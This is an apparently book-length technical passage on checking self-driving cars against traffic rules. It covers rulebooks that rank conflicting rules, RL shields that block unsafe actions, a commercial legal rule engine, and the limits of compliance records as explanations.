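Sometimes a car cannot obey every rule. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) describes a method that the self-driving company nuTonomy used to handle such conflicts. Each possible outcome gets a violation score for each rule, with 0 for full compliance. The score for speeding might be the time spent above the limit, and the score for hitting a person might be the energy transferred to their body. A rulebook then ranks the rules. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule.

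In one of their examples, a car is going too fast to stop before an obstacle but can avoid it by crossing a double solid line. "Do not collide" ranks above "do not cross the line", so the car crosses. The record can then include both the rule the car broke and the higher-ranked rule it followed. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) suggests using such justifications in a legal safety case to show that a car breaks rules only for good reason.

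A rulebook can also show that a car had no such grounds for breaking a rule. The late-braking car broke the rule about yielding to pedestrians and gained only a little time by coasting. The rulebook doesn't justify that unless it ranks progress above yielding.

Unlike a ranking, the rewards used in reinforcement learning add everything up. In the earlier calculation with the badly chosen discount factor, coasting scored better because the delay penalty of 3 points exceeded the expected collision penalty of 2.4. If collision risk ranked above delay, the car would slow down however long the delay. But a strict ranking would also make the car accept a long delay to remove a negligible risk. Halder and colleagues' planner rounds violations to a limited number of levels, so small differences can count as ties and a lower-ranked rule can determine the choice.

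How to rank the rules is partly a political question. In another example from Censi and colleagues, the car must hit either an obstacle in its own lane or an oncoming vehicle. Their rulebook ranks collisions that would be the car's fault as worse than other collisions, so the car hits the obstacle. Some people would prefer the car to minimise injuries regardless of fault. Censi and colleagues think national regulations, based on public debate, should ideally set such priorities.

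### How stable the named reason is

Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, examined whether a rulebook ranks trajectories as people do. They wrote 19 rules, grouped them and ranked the groups, with safety-critical rules at the top. They tested the rulebook on a dataset in which people had compared possible trajectories in 92 traffic scenarios. Its rankings matched the human consensus about 81% of the time, close to the typical annotator's rate of about 84%.

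The reasons were less stable than the preferences. In one variation, Chang and colleagues used the direction the car was pointing, instead of its future path, to decide whether another vehicle was in front of it or to one side. This changed the preferred trajectory in only 23 comparisons, but it changed the rule that decided the preference in 251. Agreement with people rose only from 81.0% to 81.6%. Many of the rule changes may be harmless swaps between "keep clear of the vehicle in front" and "keep clear of the vehicle on the left". Even so, two reasonable versions of a rulebook can lead to the same manoeuvre through different rules, so an investigator needs to know which version produced the record.

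Disagreements between the rulebook and people can also be informative. In one scenario, pedestrians walked up close to the car. The rulebook favoured swerving to keep a distance from them, but most people thought the car should hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the problem. Chang and colleagues suggest that rules should distinguish violations the car causes from those caused by others, much as the German motorway rule does for drivers who cut in.

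### Blocking actions that would break a rule

A rule check can also take place before the car acts. A shield is a program that stands between an RL policy and the vehicle and blocks actions that would lead to a violation. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) describes the resulting policy with a formula equivalent to

π_shield(a|s) = S(s, a) π(a|s) / Z

where S is 1 for a permitted action and 0 for a blocked one, and Z is the total probability that the original policy gave to the permitted actions. Suppose that at 12 m from the line, the late-braking policy gives coasting a probability of 90%, braking at 3 m/s² a probability of 8% and braking at 6 m/s² a probability of 2%. Only the hardest braking keeps the car within the crossing rule, so Z is 0.02 and the probability of hard braking rises from 2% to 100%. The car stops at the line. But the policy still favours coasting,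 and the passengers still feel the hard braking.

A shield has to predict violations, because at 12 m the car has not yet broken the rule. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) calculate the probability that each action will lead to a violation within a set number of steps, even if the car takes the safest available actions afterwards. Their shield blocks every action whose risk is above a chosen threshold. If every action exceeds the threshold, the shield permits only the safest one.

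Such a shield is usually a very large look-up table, so Rieder and colleagues also generate small decision trees to explain it. In their example, a vehicle is 4 m from an object. One tree shows that the situation is critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 m. A second shows that only braking is allowed because the distance is less than 5 m. A third shows that keeping the same speed would bring the vehicle within 2 m of the object, too close for braking to prevent a collision. These trees explain why the shield blocked an action, but not why the policy preferred that action.

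Shields can enforce traffic law as well as prevent collisions. *Interaction-aware Decision Making with Adaptive Strategies under Merging Scenarios* (2019) trained a merging policy with one filter that stopped the car from exceeding the speed limit and another that kept it a safe distance from the vehicle in front.

A shield can fail if its information arrives late. At 12 m/s, a delay of a tenth of a second puts the car 1.2 m closer to the line than the shield's data show, so a shield that waits until its data show a distance of 12 m would act too late. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) develops shields that allow for delayed observations and tests them in the CARLA driving simulator.

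### Effects on training and on the record

Developers can add a shield to a finished policy or use one during training. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* notes that a shielded learner collects experience more efficiently because it does not try actions already known to be unsafe. *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that shielding improves safety and learning speed. However, an inaccurate shield can block good actions, so the policy never learns that they are good.

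*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises that when a shield overrides the policy, the critic should learn from the action the car carried out and not only from the one the policy proposed. Suppose the policy proposes coasting at 12 m, the shield substitutes hard braking and the car stops safely. If the training software attributes that result to coasting, the policy learns that coasting towards pedestrians is safe.

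Even with correct bookkeeping, the policy may come to depend on the shield. In the replay experiments, the lookup-table agent never completed the full driving task after researchers removed its bad experiences from the training log. A shield prevents many such experiences. This does no harm while the shield works, but if perception misses a pedestrian, the shield lets the car coast, and the policy may never have learned to drive cautiously.

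A shield can produce a useful record if the developer stores it. For the crossing, an entry could give the time, the distance of 12 m, the proposed coasting, the rule that blocked it and the braking that replaced it. Repeated entries like this would point the developer to a fault in the policy, even if the car had always stopped in time. Some designs filter the actions before the policy chooses, and *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how the policy then selects only from actions already verified as safe. In these designs the policy never proposes a forbidden action, so the developer has to store its original probabilities to see what it would have done without the filter.

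### The Ignite and Oxford Semantic Technologies project

In 2026, Ignite and Oxford Semantic Technologies announced a commercial system for checking cars against traffic law. Ignite is a software venture of the car-parts supplier Forvia Hella. Oxford Semantic Technologies, owned by Samsung Electronics, makes RDFox, a database that draws logical conclusions from stored facts and rules. According to Computer Weekly's *Ignite, OST drive to solve autonomous vehicle challenges with AI*, their simulation-based system turns traffic laws into machine-readable rules and compares the car's behaviour with them.

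The project builds on a "Traffic Rule Engine" that HELLA (2024) announced with the testing company TÜV Rheinland. According to HELLA (2025), the engine uses sensor and map data to check planned manoeuvres against the traffic law and case law of the country where the car will drive.

The companies make two different claims. Felix Kortmann, Ignite's chief technology officer, told Computer Weekly that manufacturers could use the software to produce "deterministic evidence" of safe and compliant behaviour for European type approval. The abstract of Kortmann's conference talk, *Unlocking automated driving level 3 & 4 through explainable compliance* (2026), lists decision logs and proof trees as the evidence of compliance. A proof tree sets out the logical steps from facts and rules to a conclusion. Peter Crocker, chief executive of Oxford Semantic Technologies, went further, saying that "we can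 see exactly why a vehicle acts in a certain way".

Kortmann's claim is more plausible, because a logic engine can list the rules and facts behind each verdict. Crocker's claim would hold for a decision the engine itself made, such as rejecting an illegal lane change. If a neural network chose the manoeuvre and the engine only approved it, the proof tree would explain the approval but not the network's choice.

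No independent evaluation of the system appears to have been published. TÜV Rheinland's involvement does not count as one, because it is a partner in the rule engine. Larkin (2026) writes in *Explainable Knowledge-Based AI Could Unlock the Next Era of Autonomous Driving* that the project could, "if successful", be one of the most significant advances in certifying automated vehicles. An outside evaluator could run the engine on several hundred recorded manoeuvres that traffic lawyers had already judged, and measure how often its verdicts matched theirs.

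### Vague duties, local rules and missed pedestrians

A duty such as "take reasonable care" contains no number, so engineers have to choose one. Manas and colleagues describe several ways to do this. To define the "sufficient" distance that German law requires, one team used court decisions and the rule of thumb that the distance in metres should be half the speed in km/h, or 50 m at 100 km/h. Another team let cars exceed speed limits by 5%, to match how police enforce them. *Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles* derives thresholds from recordings of human driving, and warns that companies now interpret ambiguous laws in different ways. Typical human driving can still be careless, and a court can reject any of these numbers.

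Rules also change at borders. Turning right at a red light, an example from Manas and colleagues, is legal in most US states but not in some other countries. Censi and colleagues would start from a common rulebook and add local rules and priorities. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes modelling rules so that software can run them together and find conflicts before a car encounters one on the road.

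The most serious weakness of an onboard checker is that it relies on the car's own perception. If the late-braking car failed to detect the pedestrian until 10 m from the line, the checker would record full compliance up to that point, because the rule applies only when a pedestrian is there. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software never classified the woman as a pedestrian, so a checker using its object list would have found no breach of any duty towards pedestrians. An investigator should therefore repeat the check with positions taken from the raw sensor data.

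### Complying with a rule and acting because of it

A record of compliance does not show why the policy acted as it did. The late-braking car would have had a positive margin in all 1,000 tests with walking pedestrians, even though it was responding only to their movement.

Naming the rule that prevailed has the same limitation. "Avoiding a collision outranked staying in lane" is a true account of the decision if the planner used the rulebook to choose its trajectory. But if software applied the rulebook afterwards to a learned policy's choice, the statement is a legal justification and may not describe the cause. The policy might have crossed the solid line to avoid a puddle in front of the obstacle.

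Many lawyers would reply that the law judges compliance, not the driver's reasons for it. A driver who stops at a red light only to answer the phone has not run the light, and no court asks why the driver stopped. Censi and colleagues deliberately specify only observable outcomes, "rather than the internal states of the agent", and Manas and colleagues expect courts and regulators to judge a vehicle's actions.

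This reply works when the question is whether the car broke a rule on a particular occasion. A margin of −4.9 m/s, calculated from reliable measurements, is better evidence of that than any heat map or generated sentence. The reply is less convincing for approval, which also has to cover untested scenes, and a negative margin does not show the manufacturer what to repair.
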